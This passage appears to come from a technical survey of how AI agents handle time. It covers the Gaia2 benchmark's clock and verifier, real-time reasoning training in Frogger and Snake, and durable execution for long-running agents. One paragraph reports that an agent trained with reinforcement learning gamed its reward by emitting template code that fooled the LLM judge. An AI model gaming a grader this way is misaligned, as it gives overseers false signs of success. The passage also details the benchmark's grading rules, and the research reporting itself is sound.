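The time the model spends generating also passes on the phone's simulated clock. If the model reasons for 40 seconds before it sends a message, the message goes out 40 seconds later, and anything scheduled for those 40 seconds has happened by then. ARE does this by pausing the simulation while the model generates, measuring how long the response took, and moving the clock forward by that amount. Time spent on failed requests that the harness repeats doesn't count.

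The agent can call a tool that waits for a set period or until the next notification. The clock then jumps ahead, so scenarios that span hours can run in minutes, according to *ARE*. The clock stops after the agent reports back to the user and starts again with the user's next message.

### Ordering a cab after three minutes

In one scenario, the user asks the agent to send a chat message to each colleague they are meeting today and ask who is ordering the cab. If nobody has answered after three minutes, the agent should order one itself. With two colleagues, the shortest solution takes six turns, because Gaia2's standard harness allows one tool call per turn:

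1. Read the calendar to find the colleagues.
2. Send a message to one colleague.
3. Send a message to the other.
4. Call the wait tool.
5. Order the cab if no notification of a reply has arrived.
6. Report to the user.

The grader accepts a timed action from 5 seconds before to 25 seconds after it is due. Suppose the order is due 180 seconds after the last message and each turn takes $L$ seconds. If the agent simply waits three minutes, it spends $L$ seconds asking for the wait, 180 seconds waiting and another $L$ seconds placing the order. The order is in time only if

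$$180 + 2L \le 205,$$

so $L$ can be at most 12.5 seconds.

A slower model can compensate by waiting for less than three minutes, but it may then miss a late reply. To take every possible reply into account, it has to wait the full 180 seconds before it begins turn 5, which leaves 25 seconds to place the order. A model that needs 45 seconds has to begin turn 5 at least 20 seconds early. If a colleague writes "I'll get it" during those 20 seconds, the agent orders a second cab.

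Meta capped Time scenarios at five minutes to make them easier to write and run. A three-minute wait leaves two minutes for everything else, or 20 seconds for each of the six turns.

In other Time scenarios, the agent must repeat an action, such as sending a message every 30 seconds for five minutes, or react to events, such as by deleting every email that mentions "Black Friday" as it arrives. When the agent should act immediately, the annotators set the due time two seconds after the event, so the agent has 27 seconds to act. Acting late was much less of a problem in SentinelBench, where most conditions stayed true once they were met.

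### How the verifier grades a run

For each scenario, annotators wrote down the smallest set of write actions that solves it and the dependencies among them. After a run, ARE's verifier compares the agent's write actions with this reference:

1. It checks that the agent used each write tool the same number of times as the reference.
2. It looks for an agent action that matches each reference action. Fields such as an email's ID must be identical, and a language model judges whether free text, such as the body of a message, is equivalent.
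3. It checks the causal order. If two actions both depend on a third, the agent can do them in either order, but only after the third.
4. If the reference gives an action a delay of more than one second, it checks the action's time against the window.

The run passes only if every reference action has a match. Read actions don't count, so the agent can take any number of them.

Under the first check, a run fails if the agent sends the colleagues a polite reminder after two minutes, even if the cab comes on time. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) translated part of the benchmark into ten other languages and found that this check also fails agents that make a harmless mistake and then correct it. They conclude that the check overstates the failure rate.

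Froger and colleagues compared the verifier's verdicts with human labels on 450 runs, and the two agreed on 98% of them. People agreed with 99% of its passes, and it passed 95% of the runs that people considered successful. A language model that judged the whole run at once agreed with people on only 72% of runs, mostly because it passed too many failed ones.

This accuracy didn't guarantee reliable rewards in training. When Meta used an early version of the verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning, the agent learned to respond to search questions with long strings of template code instead of answers. The code confused the language model that judged free text, so it accepted the responses. Adding a general check on message style stopped this.

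### What the 2025 models scored

Gaia2 has 800 scenarios, 160 for each of five abilities: execution, search, ambiguity, adaptability and time. Meta also made two modified versions of a 160-scenario subset, one with random tool failures and irrelevant events and one in which other agents replace the apps. The total is 1,120 scenarios. Each model attempted every scenario three times, and the overall score is the average over the seven groups of 160. The table shows some of the results from September 2025.

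| Model | Overall | Execution | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 42.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking | 37.8% | 62.1% | 8.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 34.8% | 57.9% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5 (low reasoning) | 34.6% | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 39.2% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 18.2% | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o | 7.4% | 8.3% | 5.8% |

The best overall model passed none of its 480 attempts at Time scenarios. For GPT-5, each increase in reasoning raised the overall score and lowered the Time score. GPT-4o was one of the weakest models overall but did better on Time than any version of GPT-5.

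More reasoning didn't always lower the Time score. Claude 4 Sonnet scored about the same with and without thinking. Froger and colleagues found that the thinking version wrote more per turn but took fewer turns, which may have kept its total time down. The gap between Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro is within the margin of error.

### Removing the thinking time

The low Time scores could mean that the models were too slow or that they handled time badly. To measure the effect of slowness, Meta reran the Time scenarios in an "instant" mode, in which every action takes one second on the simulated clock no matter how long the model reasons. In the cab scenario, a model that waited three minutes would then place the order at 182 seconds, well inside the window.

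GPT-5 with high reasoning rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Fast models with little reasoning, such as Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, gained less. So in about a third of its attempts, GPT-5 with high reasoning could choose the right actions at the right moments and failed only because it was slow.

About two thirds of its attempts failed even in instant mode. Some of these failures must be errors in handling time, such as waiting the wrong length of time or ignoring a reply. Others are ordinary errors, such as messaging the wrong person, because a Time scenario also requires the agent to search the phone and fill in the right details. Comparing the two modes can't separate the two kinds of error. A third run, in instant mode with the timing check switched off, could separate them, because any attempt that passed only without the check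 would have failed on timing alone.

Adaptability scenarios give a rough idea of how often agents fail for reasons other than timing, because they also require the agent to react to later events but don't focus on deadlines. GPT-5 with high reasoning scored 40.4% on them and Sonnet 38.1%. GPT-5 did only slightly worse on Time in instant mode than on Adaptability, so most of its remaining failures may have little to do with time. Sonnet's gap was larger, at 11 points.

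### Does the benchmark measure the model or the server?

One objection to the default scores is that they depend partly on how fast a provider runs the model. If a provider cuts the time per turn from 15 seconds to 10, an agent that simply waits three minutes goes from failing the cab scenario to passing it, even though its weights are the same. *ARE* treats inference speed as a property of the model and excludes only infrastructure problems, such as server errors. But speed also depends on the hardware, so it is at least partly a property of the service. Meta also saw lower scores when it ran proprietary models against a real clock, because the providers limited how many requests it could send. It left those results out as irreproducible.

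The default score is still useful to someone choosing a service, since a late cab is a problem whatever caused the delay. For comparing models, counting a fixed time per token would be fairer, because it would still penalize long reasoning but give the same result on any hardware. Sehgal and colleagues used a similar rule in their negotiation experiments.

Another objection is that the standard harness is at fault. It makes one tool call per turn, and some Time scenarios require several actions within the same narrow window. *ARE* concedes that these may be impossible with this harness. Froger and colleagues' parallel-call harness allows several calls in one turn, but it hardly changed the Time scores:

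| Model | Time score, one call per turn | Time score, parallel calls |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 8.1% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 5.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5 (low reasoning) | 2.3% | 1.0% |

These changes are small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5 with low reasoning finished Time scenarios 207 seconds faster on average but still passed almost none of them.

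This supports Froger and colleagues' conclusion that the models are the main limit, but only for this kind of harness. Even with parallel calls, the model can't see a notification until it finishes generating, which is the problem in the cab scenario for any model that needs more than 25 seconds per turn. A harness like Yakushev and colleagues', which lets one strand of the model monitor events while another reasons, could help more. The test also left out GPT-5 with high reasoning, which had the most to gain from a faster harness.

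### Varying the amount of reasoning

Froger and colleagues argue that agents need "adaptive compute", meaning quick, light reasoning for routine steps and deeper reasoning only where a step needs it. GPT-5's results suggest that a single fixed setting is a poor choice. With high reasoning it was too slow for any Time scenario under the default clock, but with minimal reasoning it made so many other mistakes that it scored only 5.2% on Time.

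In the cab scenario, the steps need very different amounts of thought. Working out which colleagues the user means may take some reasoning, but the agent can do that before it sends any messages and the three minutes begin. Once it wakes up, it only has to check whether anyone has replied, which a model that planned the order in advance could do in a few seconds.

This only works if the agent can prepare. If it has to react to an email whose content it can't predict, it must do the hard thinking after the time limit has started. Froger and colleagues didn't test an agent that varies its reasoning, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Schneider and colleagues trained a model to make this kind of tradeoff in video games.

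### Newer models and a training run

As of June 2026, the newest entry on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* was dated September 30, 2025. The leaderboard adds DeepSeek-V3.1 to the models above, with a score of 1.7% on Time. No model on the leaderboard scores above 8.5% on Time.

Caciolai and colleagues tested newer models in August 2026, but only on execution, search, ambiguity and adaptability. In English, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 82.7%, GPT-5.4 68.4%, Kimi K2.6 66.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 62.2%. They left Time and the two modified versions of the benchmark for later because current agents were furthest from solving them.

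Their scores aren't comparable with the 2025 ones, because a scenario counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. If attempts were independent, a model that passed 44% of them would reach Opus 4.7's score of 82.7%. Attempts at the same scenario aren't independent, so Opus 4.7's rate per attempt must be well above 44%, but it can't be calculated from the paper's English averages. GPT-5 with high reasoning passed 60.3% of single attempts on the same four groups. The two studies also used different harnesses.

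GPT-6 Astra's results on AgentTime suggest that some newer models handle time better, so the 2025 Time scores are probably a poor guide to current models.

*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) trained the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B on 458 Gaia2 scenarios covering all five abilities. The reward was 1 if the run passed the verifier, including its time windows, and 0 otherwise. The method trains eight copies of a model at once and replaces weak copies with stronger ones. On scenarios from phones that the models hadn't seen in training, it beat eight separate training runs. The paper reports one success rate for all five abilities combined, so it isn't clear whether the model got better at timing.

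An all-or-nothing reward makes timing hard to learn. A cab ordered ten seconds too late earns 0, the same as no cab. Xu and colleagues started with six attempts per scenario, and a scenario contributed nothing to the weight update if all its attempts had the same result. If a model passes 5% of its attempts at Time scenarios, about three quarters of the groups of six attempts contain no success. A reward that shrank gradually with lateness would let the model learn from more of these groups.

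Their list of changes to ARE doesn't include the clock, so it presumably still advanced while the model generated its responses. The same graphics processors generated those responses, updated the model's weights, ran evaluations and served the judge. An attempt could miss its time window because the hardware was busy, which adds noise to the reward. Advancing the clock by a fixed amount per token would avoid this problem too.

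They also rewrote the system prompt to explain when to report to the user and when to wait for notifications, so some of the final performance may come from the prompt. If the model spent more than 30 minutes generating, they counted the run as a failure and trained on it, whereas VerlTool leaves such runs out of the weight update.

### Scheduled actions in a simulated home

In Gaia2's cab scenario, the agent has to be running when the order is due. Smart-home systems can carry out a scheduled action without the agent, so a slow model can't cause it to happen late. *Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on this in an adaptation of the smart-home simulator SimuHome. The agents had to run a device for a set period, check conditions again after a change, or cancel a scheduled action that had become unsafe.

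Fifteen of the tasks had timing requirements. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 met all the timing requirements on 10 of these tasks, and Codex did so on 8, whether it used GPT-6 Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol. With so few tasks, the difference between 10 and 8 means little.

Agents in Claude Code and Codex often scheduled an action, but the device was in the wrong state at a later checkpoint, or the room hadn't reached the target conditions by the deadline. To avoid this, an agent has to check the effect of the scheduled action early enough to correct any problem. This again requires a wait of the right length or a notification from the home system.

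The harness also made a large difference. Across all the home tasks, Opus 5 averaged 94% in Claude Code, 91% in Pi, 75% in Hermes and 45% in Factory Droid. In Hermes, the agents sometimes never set up the future action.

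## Frogger and Snake: training a model to reason under time pressure

In Gaia2, no single amount of reasoning suited GPT-5. Schneider and colleagues trained a small model to vary how much it reasoned in simple versions of two old video games, Frogger and Snake. In Frogger, a frog has to cross several lanes of traffic. In Snake, a growing snake has to eat items on a small board without hitting a wall, an obstacle or its own body.

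### The real-time loop

Unlike the synchronous loop, the real-time loop starts the model and lets the game go on:

```
1  history = [prompt, first observation]
2  while game is not over:
3      start or continue model(history)     # no await
4      wait(interval)
5      if model has produced an action:
6          action = the model's action
7      else:
8          action = NULL
9      observation = environment.apply(action)
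10     history = history + [new reasoning, action, observation]
```

On line 4, the program waits for a fixed interval, whether or not the model has finished. If the model has no action ready, the program applies the NULL action and the game advances. In Frogger, for example, the cars move while the frog stays in its lane. The model continues reasoning during the next interval. If the interval is very long, the model always finishes in time and the loop behaves like the synchronous one.

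Schneider and colleagues measure the interval between game steps in tokens. At an interval of 50, the game advances each time the model generates 50 tokens, or about two sentences. A model that needs 400 tokens to choose a move misses seven turns before it makes one.

### Real-time reinforcement learning before language models

Robotics researchers faced this problem earlier, because a robot's surroundings change while the robot computes. In the standard version of the learning algorithm SARSA, an agent observes, chooses an action, updates its estimates and only then acts. In *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments*, Travnik, Mathewson and colleagues (2018) had the agent act before updating. They tested both versions on a robot arm that moved towards an egg until a person pressed a button. With 50 milliseconds of added computation per step, the standard version failed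 to stop in time more than four times as often as the reordered one, which did about as well as a hard-wired stop.

Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, gave the agent exactly one time step to choose an action. While the agent looks at state $s_t$, the previously chosen action $a_t$ is already taking effect, so the next state and the next action come from

$$p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\;\pi(a_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

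where $p$ describes the environment and $\pi$ the agent. The agent therefore has to know which action is under way as well as the current state. Ramstedt and Pal proved that this is equivalent to an ordinary turn-based environment with a delay of one step. Existing algorithms can thus run in real time, but the popular Soft Actor-Critic did worse there. It has to learn the delay from experience, while an algorithm that Ramstedt and Pal designed around the delay did better.

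Large models often need far more than one step. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, split the reward an agent loses relative to perfect play into three parts:

$$\Delta_{\rm realtime} = \Delta_{\rm learn} + \Delta_{\rm inaction} + \Delta_{\rm delay}.$$

An agent loses reward while it learns, even in a synchronous environment. It loses reward through inaction when it has no action ready and a default, such as pressing no button, applies instead. It loses reward through delay when its action arrives after the observation it was based on has become old.

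A Game Boy shows about 60 frames per second, so a network that takes 200 milliseconds per action can act on only one frame in twelve. To fix this, Riemer and colleagues run copies of the network with staggered starting times. Twelve copies would supply an action for every frame, though each action would still be based on an image 200 milliseconds old.

This delay matters more in less predictable games. Riemer and colleagues' worst-case bound on the loss from delay grows with $1 - p^k$, where $k$ is the number of steps that pass during the computation and $p$ is the probability of the likeliest next state in the least predictable situation. With $k = 12$, the expression is 11% for $p = 0.99$ and 72% for $p = 0.9$. In their experiments, delayed networks beat human players at the fairly predictable Atari game Krull but struggled at Boxing, where the opponent moves erratically. *Real-time Reinforcement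 Learning*, an article from the researchers' institute, Mila, describes a companion design that shortens the delay by letting new observations skip most of the network's layers.

Riemer and colleagues assume that a network takes about the same time for every action and leave variable thinking times to future work. A reasoning language model can think for 20 tokens or 20,000, so it can take longer to make a better decision.

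### AgileThinker: a planner and a fast player

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Real-Time Reasoning Gym to study this tradeoff. Its three games are Snake, Freeway (which resembles Frogger), and Overcooked, in which the agent cooks with a scripted partner. The game advances after every 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. If the agent has not chosen an action by then, it keeps moving in the same direction in Freeway and Snake and stands idle in Overcooked.

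The experiments compared AgileThinker with two ordinary kinds of agent. The reactive agent, DeepSeek-V3, answers at every step without extended reasoning. The planning agent, DeepSeek-R1, reasons for as long as it needs and then carries out a sequence of moves. AgileThinker runs both models. R1 reasons continuously, and towards the end of each step V3 receives the latest state of the game and whatever R1 has written so far, then picks a move.

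In one game of Snake, the reactive agent went for the nearest apple and trapped itself. R1 identified the trap but was still analyzing a state from two steps earlier, so the planning agent acted too late. In AgileThinker, V3 read R1's unfinished reasoning and steered towards a safer apple.

These are the average scores over the three games at medium difficulty, where 1 is the best score that any agent reached:

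| Tokens per step | 32,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive agent | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Planning agent | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| AgileThinker | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.58 |

AgileThinker's advantage is large in the middle of this range and less certain at the fast end. In Snake at 4,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent scored 0.48 and AgileThinker 0.42. When Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment on hard games with the newer DeepSeek-V3.2, the reactive agent again scored slightly higher at 4,000 tokens, averaging 0.42 against 0.39. The planner may not write enough in such short steps to be useful.

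A developer also has to decide how much of each step to give the fast model. With 8,000 tokens per step, the best share was about 5,000 in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games. The paper describes the planner as running throughout each step, but pseudocode from the Stanford SALT Lab, where the project is based, runs it only until the fast model starts. If the paper's description is accurate, AgileThinker may have had somewhat more computation than the agents it beat.

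The advantage held in a test with a real clock, but 8,000 tokens took about six minutes at the speed of DeepSeek's service. The games are real-time in structure but much slower than games people play.

### Three changes to training

Schneider and colleagues train a single model to decide how to split its time between thinking and acting, instead of fixing the split in advance. They change the usual training in three ways.

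The model trains in the real-time loop, so if it thinks for too long, a car can hit the frog. The ordinary grader then gives that attempt a low score, which makes a separate penalty for long reasoning unnecessary.

New observations also enter the model's context while it is still reasoning. Suppose the model reasons through three intervals before it moves. If observations come only after actions, as in a synchronous loop, its context reads

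$$s_0,\; r_0,\; r_1,\; r_2,\; a_2,\; s_3,$$

where $s$ is a state of the game, $r$ a stretch of reasoning and $a$ an action. The model chooses $a_2$ from a picture of the board that is two moves old. With what the paper calls decoupled observations, the context reads

$$s_0,\; r_0,\; s_1,\; r_1,\; s_2,\; r_2,\; a_2,\; s_3,$$

and the model can notice in the middle of its reasoning that a car has moved next to the frog.

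The third change is a schedule that starts with long intervals and gradually shortens them. At training step $n$, the interval is

$$\Delta_n = \Delta_{\rm start}\,\rho^{\lfloor n/\kappa \rfloor}, \qquad \rho = \left(\frac{\Delta_{\rm end}}{\Delta_{\rm start}}\right)^{\kappa/N},$$

where $N$ is the total number of training steps and $\kappa$ the number of steps between changes. For a run that goes from 1,600 tokens to 50 over 640 steps, with a change every 40, there are 16 changes and $\rho = (1/32)^{1/16} \approx 0.805$. Each change therefore shortens the interval by about a fifth:

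| Training step | 0 | 40 | 160 | 320 | 480 | 600 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per interval | 1,600 | 1,288 | 673 | 283 | 119 | 62 | 50 |

The interval stays above 100 tokens for the first 520 training steps, and by this formula it reaches 50 only as training ends, so the model can first learn the game with plenty of time to think, then learn to play with less.

### Setup and results in Snake

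The researchers started from Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, and trained it with GRPO, a method that scores each attempt relative to others at the same task (eight here). Each game has four tasks, one of which they picked at random and kept out of training. In Frogger, the model trained on a plain crossing, a crossing with three checkpoints and a crossing turned by 90 degrees. The unseen task was a round trip from the starting square. In Snake, the unseen task was to eat five numbered items in ascending order. Every test used 256 new starting layouts with eight attempts at each.

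They added the changes one at a time in Snake to see what each contributes. The table gives the average reward, where 1 means the model ate everything it should.

| | Trained tasks, 200 tokens | 100 | 50 | Unseen task, 200 tokens | 100 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous training | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| + real-time practice | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
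| + decoupled observations | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| + schedule | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Practicing in real time makes the biggest difference. The resulting scores are nearly the same at every speed, which suggests that the model learned to answer quickly with little reasoning, though the table isn't enough to confirm this. Decoupled observations help a lot on the trained tasks at 200 tokens but very little at 100 or 50. If a model usually answers within one interval, it usually has no unfinished reasoning when a new observation arrives. The schedule helps most at the short intervals, perhaps because the model first learns to reason across several intervals and keeps doing so when they shrink.

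That explanation would be easier to check if the researchers had also tested the schedule without decoupled observations. Each row of the table adds a change to the row above it, so the gain credited to a change depends on the order in which the changes were added. The table also omits the spread between training runs, which can be large in reinforcement learning. On the unseen task at 50 tokens, the schedule adds only three points, so the fastest play carries over to new rules less well than the trained-task scores suggest.

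### Too slow or wrong

Schneider and colleagues compared their full method with a version of S1, a technique that cuts off a model's reasoning at a token limit and forces it to answer. They trained this version with the limit set to one interval, so it always acts in time. Over both games and all speeds, the full method earned 83% of the possible reward on the unseen tasks, S1 earned 61%, and AgileThinker, built around the synchronously trained model, earned 18%. The full method's gain over S1 is therefore 22 points. The paper's headline gain of 55 points on unseen tasks is over the best method without real-time reasoning training, a comparison that excludes S1.

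The researchers also sorted the failures in Frogger's round trip into logic errors and real-time errors. A logic error is a wrong move, such as stepping in front of a car. A real-time error happens when a car hits the frog while the model is still thinking.

| Interval | Training | Won | Logic error | Real-time error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 tokens | Synchronous | 49.2% | 0.0% | 50.8% |
| 400 tokens | S1 | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
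| 400 tokens | Full method | 94.6% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| 50 tokens | Synchronous | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| 50 tokens | S1 | 24.2% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| 50 tokens | Full method | 69.3% | 11.7% | 19.0% |

The synchronous model made no logic errors at 400 or 50 tokens, but this is evidence of good judgment only at 400, where it won every game in which it moved in time. At 50 tokens, it always ran out of time first. S1 had the opposite problem, and its win rate had already dropped to 27.8% at 200 tokens, where the full method still won 91.8%.

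The full method can spend several intervals on a difficult crossing and answer at once when the way is clear, which S1's fixed limit doesn't allow. This probably explains much of the gap, but S1 also trained at its final limit from the start, while the full method used a gradual schedule. An S1 model trained on that schedule might have made fewer logic errors, but the paper doesn't include one.

### How far the result reaches

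Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one small model, in two two-dimensional games with few possible moves. They also note that their schedule requires controlling the environment's speed, which is possible in a simulator but not in the physical world.

The training schedule ends at the interval under test, which implies that a separate model was trained for each target interval. If so, the results don't show one model adjusting to a game that speeds up or slows down. A deployed agent would need to make such adjustments, since its server's speed and the pace of events both vary.

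The token clock's accuracy is also less certain at these speeds. Schneider and colleagues rely on Wen and colleagues' finding that token counts track real time almost perfectly, but Wen and colleagues used steps of at least 4,000 tokens, 80 times the shortest interval here. A server also takes some time to read each new observation, which is easy to ignore next to the time it takes to generate 4,000 tokens but perhaps not next to the time for 50.

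Decoupled observations may be harder to use outside games. A Snake board of 80 squares takes little text to describe, so adding it every 50 tokens uses little context. A web page or a build log could run to thousands of tokens, and a copy at every interval would soon fill the context. It would make more sense to show an office agent only what has changed. In Gaia2's cab scenario, a colleague's reply could then reach the model while it was writing the order, instead of on the next turn. Some coding harnesses already let users add instructions while the model is working, according to Yakushev and colleagues, so some products already have at least part of what this requires.

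Neither game trains an agent to be patient. The agent never starts a slow job, has nothing to wait for except a gap in the traffic, and always loses if it does nothing for long. A model that learned to hurry in Frogger might even poll a CI server more often. Testing that would require mixing fast and slow tasks in the same training run.

### Current models in faster games

Larger and newer models have the same weakness. *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) pairs each real-time task with a version that waits for the model. GPT-6 Astra on its highest reasoning setting solved 66% of the waiting tasks and 9% of the real-time ones. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57% and 5%. Raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to the highest setting added eight percentage points on the waiting tasks and one on the real-time ones.

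*ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models in a multiplayer shooter where they collect coins, dodge turrets and fight one another. The game and each agent run in separate threads, so no agent waits for another. The game advances every 250 or 40 milliseconds, and an agent with no action ready stands still. Even with extended reasoning turned off, Gemini 3.1 Pro took a median of 3.2 seconds to respond, or about 13 game steps at the slower speed.

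| Score on the level where four agents cooperate | Turn-based | 250 ms | 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Simple rule-based program | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Once the game ran in real time, a program with a few fixed rules beat both language models. To confirm that delay was the cause, the researchers artificially delayed Qwen3.5-27B's decisions without changing them. Three extra seconds of delay lowered its average score across four kinds of level from 0.33 to 0.12. A harness with memory and several rounds of reasoning improved Gemini's turn-based play, but it raised the median response time to 5.9 seconds and made play at 40 milliseconds worse.

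How much this matters depends on the task. Wang, Zhao and colleagues added the same running clock to a cooking environment and a building environment. At 40 milliseconds, Gemini's success rate stayed at 55% in cooking and fell from 45% to 40% in building, while in the shooter it fell from 70% to 5%. Much office work is probably closer to the cooking task, where things mostly stay put until somebody moves them.

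*ROAR* also includes a small training experiment that qualifies Schneider and colleagues' case against synchronous training. The researchers trained Gemma-4 E4B, a small model, on the single-player level with the game paused during every decision. Its score rose from 0.06 to 0.17 in turn-based play, from 0.00 to 0.14 at 250 milliseconds, and from 0.00 to 0.08 at 40 milliseconds. The skills learned in the paused game thus carried over to the running one, whereas Schneider and colleagues' synchronous model collapsed.

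The difference may lie in how long the models think. Gemma answers without reasoning, in about 65 milliseconds, so at 250 milliseconds the delay hardly affects its performance. The synchronous Qwen model had learned to reason at length because nothing in its training penalized that. If so, training in a frozen environment does a lot of harm to a model that learns to use the free time, but little to one that answers quickly. One small model on one level is weak evidence, but the idea also fits the gradual loss at 40 milliseconds, where Gemma becomes slower than the game.

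### Dividing the work without retraining

AsyncLLM, Yakushev and colleagues' framework for running several strands of one model at once, does not change the model's weights. Each strand stores its processed text in its own block of memory, which the other strands can use directly, so one strand can follow another's reasoning token by token. In AgileThinker, by contrast, the fast model has to read the planner's text before it can use it.

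Yakushev and colleagues tried this in two scenarios based on the shooter Doom. One strand worked out a course of action, such as turning right until the gun points at a particular enemy, and another turned that plan into a move for each frame. This agent reacted much faster than the same model reasoning and acting in sequence, and it kept the benefit of reasoning. They present this as a demonstration of a basic ability and don't claim that the agent plays well.

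The monitoring test is closer to ordinary agent work. The agent reads a stream of system logs and has to identify problems such as a memory leak. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B got 21 of 34 tasks right when it read the whole log before answering. With AsyncLLM, it got 19 right and answered after reading a little over half of the log on average. An ordinary agent that could answer early got 16 right after reading about the same amount. Differences of two or three tasks could be luck, but AsyncLLM also needed less than 60% as many processing steps as the early-answering agent.

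In this test, the prompt included an extra paragraph that told the model to consider only resource problems and keep its reasoning short. Without it, the model fell behind the logs and its accuracy dropped below 10%. The strands therefore don't remove the need to decide how much to think. The developer made that decision in the prompt, whereas Schneider and colleagues would have the model learn to make it.

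The extra strands add fairly little computing time. On one data-center chip, a single strand of the 35-billion-parameter model generated 96 tokens per second and two strands together generated 169, so each ran about 12% slower than it would alone. But a developer needs to run the model on the researchers' own engine, which rules out models available only through a company's servers.

Slow thinking can also be done between attempts instead of during the game. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6.1-sol beat the faster model Jev when games paused and lost to it when they kept running. In the paper's method, a slow teacher model studies a fast model's failures, tests corrections in paused games and writes instructions for the next attempt. The fast model then plays without the teacher. Like a harness's stored notes, this works only when the next game resembles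 the last one.

The AsyncLLM paper names training models to be better asynchronous agents as a next step, so its approach competes less directly with Schneider and colleagues' than it first appears to. A model that had practiced in real time could also serve as the fast strand. Schneider and colleagues' comparison with AgileThinker doesn't show whether that would help, because they ran AgileThinker with a model trained only in frozen games and allowed it at most 400 tokens per step, a tenth of the shortest step Wen and colleagues designed it for.

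## Agents that run for days: durable execution and event triggers

In Frogger, a model can lose by thinking for a few seconds too long. An agent that handles purchasing may have weeks, and it spends nearly all of that time waiting for people and other companies. Developers can't count on a single process running that long, so they save the agent's progress, shut it down and restart it when a new event arrives.

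Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, explains this approach with an agent called Stock Replenisher, which keeps a manufacturer supplied with parts. When a part runs low, the agent collects offers from suppliers and picks one. Once the procurement manager approves the price, the agent orders the part and tracks the delivery. The manager takes two days to answer and the delivery takes three weeks. In the meantime, the supplier may raise the price, ask a question or not answer at all.

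If this takes 12 one-minute turns, the agent is active for 12 minutes in 23 days, or about 0.04% of the time.

### From the shortage to the delivery

The simplest design keeps the agent's process running while it waits. Van Dongen and Shilman (2025), in *AI Agents should be serverless and durable*, point out that this fails on Amazon's Lambda, a service that runs programs on demand. Lambda stops a program after 15 minutes, and an approval might take three hours. On a server without such a limit, a restart would still erase whatever the agent held in memory.

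Durable execution solves this by saving the result of every step that involves the outside world. After a wait or a crash, the program runs again from the top, but it reads the saved results of finished steps instead of repeating them. A simplified Stock Replenisher might look like this:

```
1  quotes = step("quotes", ask_suppliers)
2  choice = step("choice", ask_model, quotes)
3  step("request", message_manager, choice)
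4  answer = wait_for("approval", limit = 3 days)
5  if answer == "approved":
6      order = step("order", place_order, choice)
7      goods = wait_for("delivery", limit = 5 weeks)
```

`step` looks in a log for a result under the given name and returns it if there is one. Otherwise, it does the work, saves the result and returns it. `wait_for` saves what the program is waiting for and the deadline, and then the process stops. The program starts again when an event arrives, such as the manager's answer, or when a timer goes off.

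| When | What starts the program | Read from the log | New work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Low-stock event | Nothing | Get quotes, choose a supplier, ask the manager |
| Wednesday | The manager's approval | Quotes, choice, request | Place the order |
| Three weeks later | Delivery notice | Everything up to the order | Close the task |

The programming blog morling.dev demonstrates the replay with a small program that adds the numbers 0 to 4, one per step. After failing in the third step, the program started again under the same identifier, read the results of the finished steps from a database and reached the correct total of 10.

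The model call on line 2 has to be a step too, because a model can answer the same question differently the second time. On Wednesday, a fresh call might choose a different supplier from the one the manager approved. According to the data company Airbyte, the durable execution systems Temporal, Restate and Inngest all save the results of model calls. In most agents, the model decides on the steps as it goes, so the program is the ordinary agent loop with every model response and tool result saved. Replaying the log then rebuilds the model's history.

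Waits also have to survive a restart. Restate lists three requirements: the program keeps a record of which approvals and timers it was waiting for, a timer keeps its remaining time, and the wait uses no computing resources. An ordinary `sleep` command meets none of them. If a server restarted every night and a three-day limit started over each time, the limit would never run out.

### Retries that order twice

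A program that logs each result after doing the work can crash between the two steps. Suppose Stock Replenisher orders 500 bearings for $5,000 and the supplier accepts, but the server crashes before the result is logged. When the program restarts, it finds no entry for the order, just as it would if the crash had come before the order went out. If the program always retries, the manufacturer sometimes gets 1,000 bearings, and if it never retries, the manufacturer sometimes gets none. Writing the log entry first doesn't solve the problem, because the log could then record an order that never went out.

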